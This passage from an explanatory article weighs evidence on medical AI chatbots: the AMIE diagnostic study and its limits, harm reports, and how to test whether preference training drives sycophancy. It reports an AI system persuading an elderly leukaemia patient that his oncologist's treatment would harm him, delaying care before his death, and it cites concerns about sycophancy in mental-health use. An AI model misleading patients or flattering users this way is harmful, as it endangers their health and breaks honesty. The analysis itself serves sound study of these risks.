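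AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Physicians who did not know who had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinic doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the study did not test the effects of following them.

The study had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, although some did not have time to read them. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to measure its accuracy.

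The study provides no evidence about medical preference training, because this version of AMIE had no medical fine-tuning. Brodeur and colleagues built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. They adapted it through detailed instructions, refined using clinicians' feedback and simulated patients. An earlier version of AMIE had learned from a reward model trained on human and AI ratings, but the patients in this study did not use that version.

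Reports of harm mostly come from people who used chatbots without such supervision. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, an AI system wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. By the time he agreed to the treatment it was too late, and he died of the cancer. The case shows that a false belief can persist despite doctors' objections, but not which part of the system's training was at fault.

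Evidence about mental health is even harder to interpret. *When the market asks no price* cites a report of 12 hospital admissions in one year associated with psychotic episodes and chatbot use, but a count of admissions cannot establish that the chatbots caused the episodes. The paper also mentions lawsuits against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies that allege chatbot conversations had fatal outcomes. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration has nevertheless identified sycophancy as a specific risk of mental health devices that use generative AI.

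A randomised trial comparing patients who used a chatbot with patients who did not would measure the effect of the whole system, so even a large one could leave the role of preference training unclear. A developer would still have to test the system with and without preference training and report both results.

Developers may already have the models they need for this. OpenAI says it tests many training changes separately before combining them, and that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. If it still has those separate versions, it could run its newer sycophancy tests on them and publish how much of the problem came from users' ratings.
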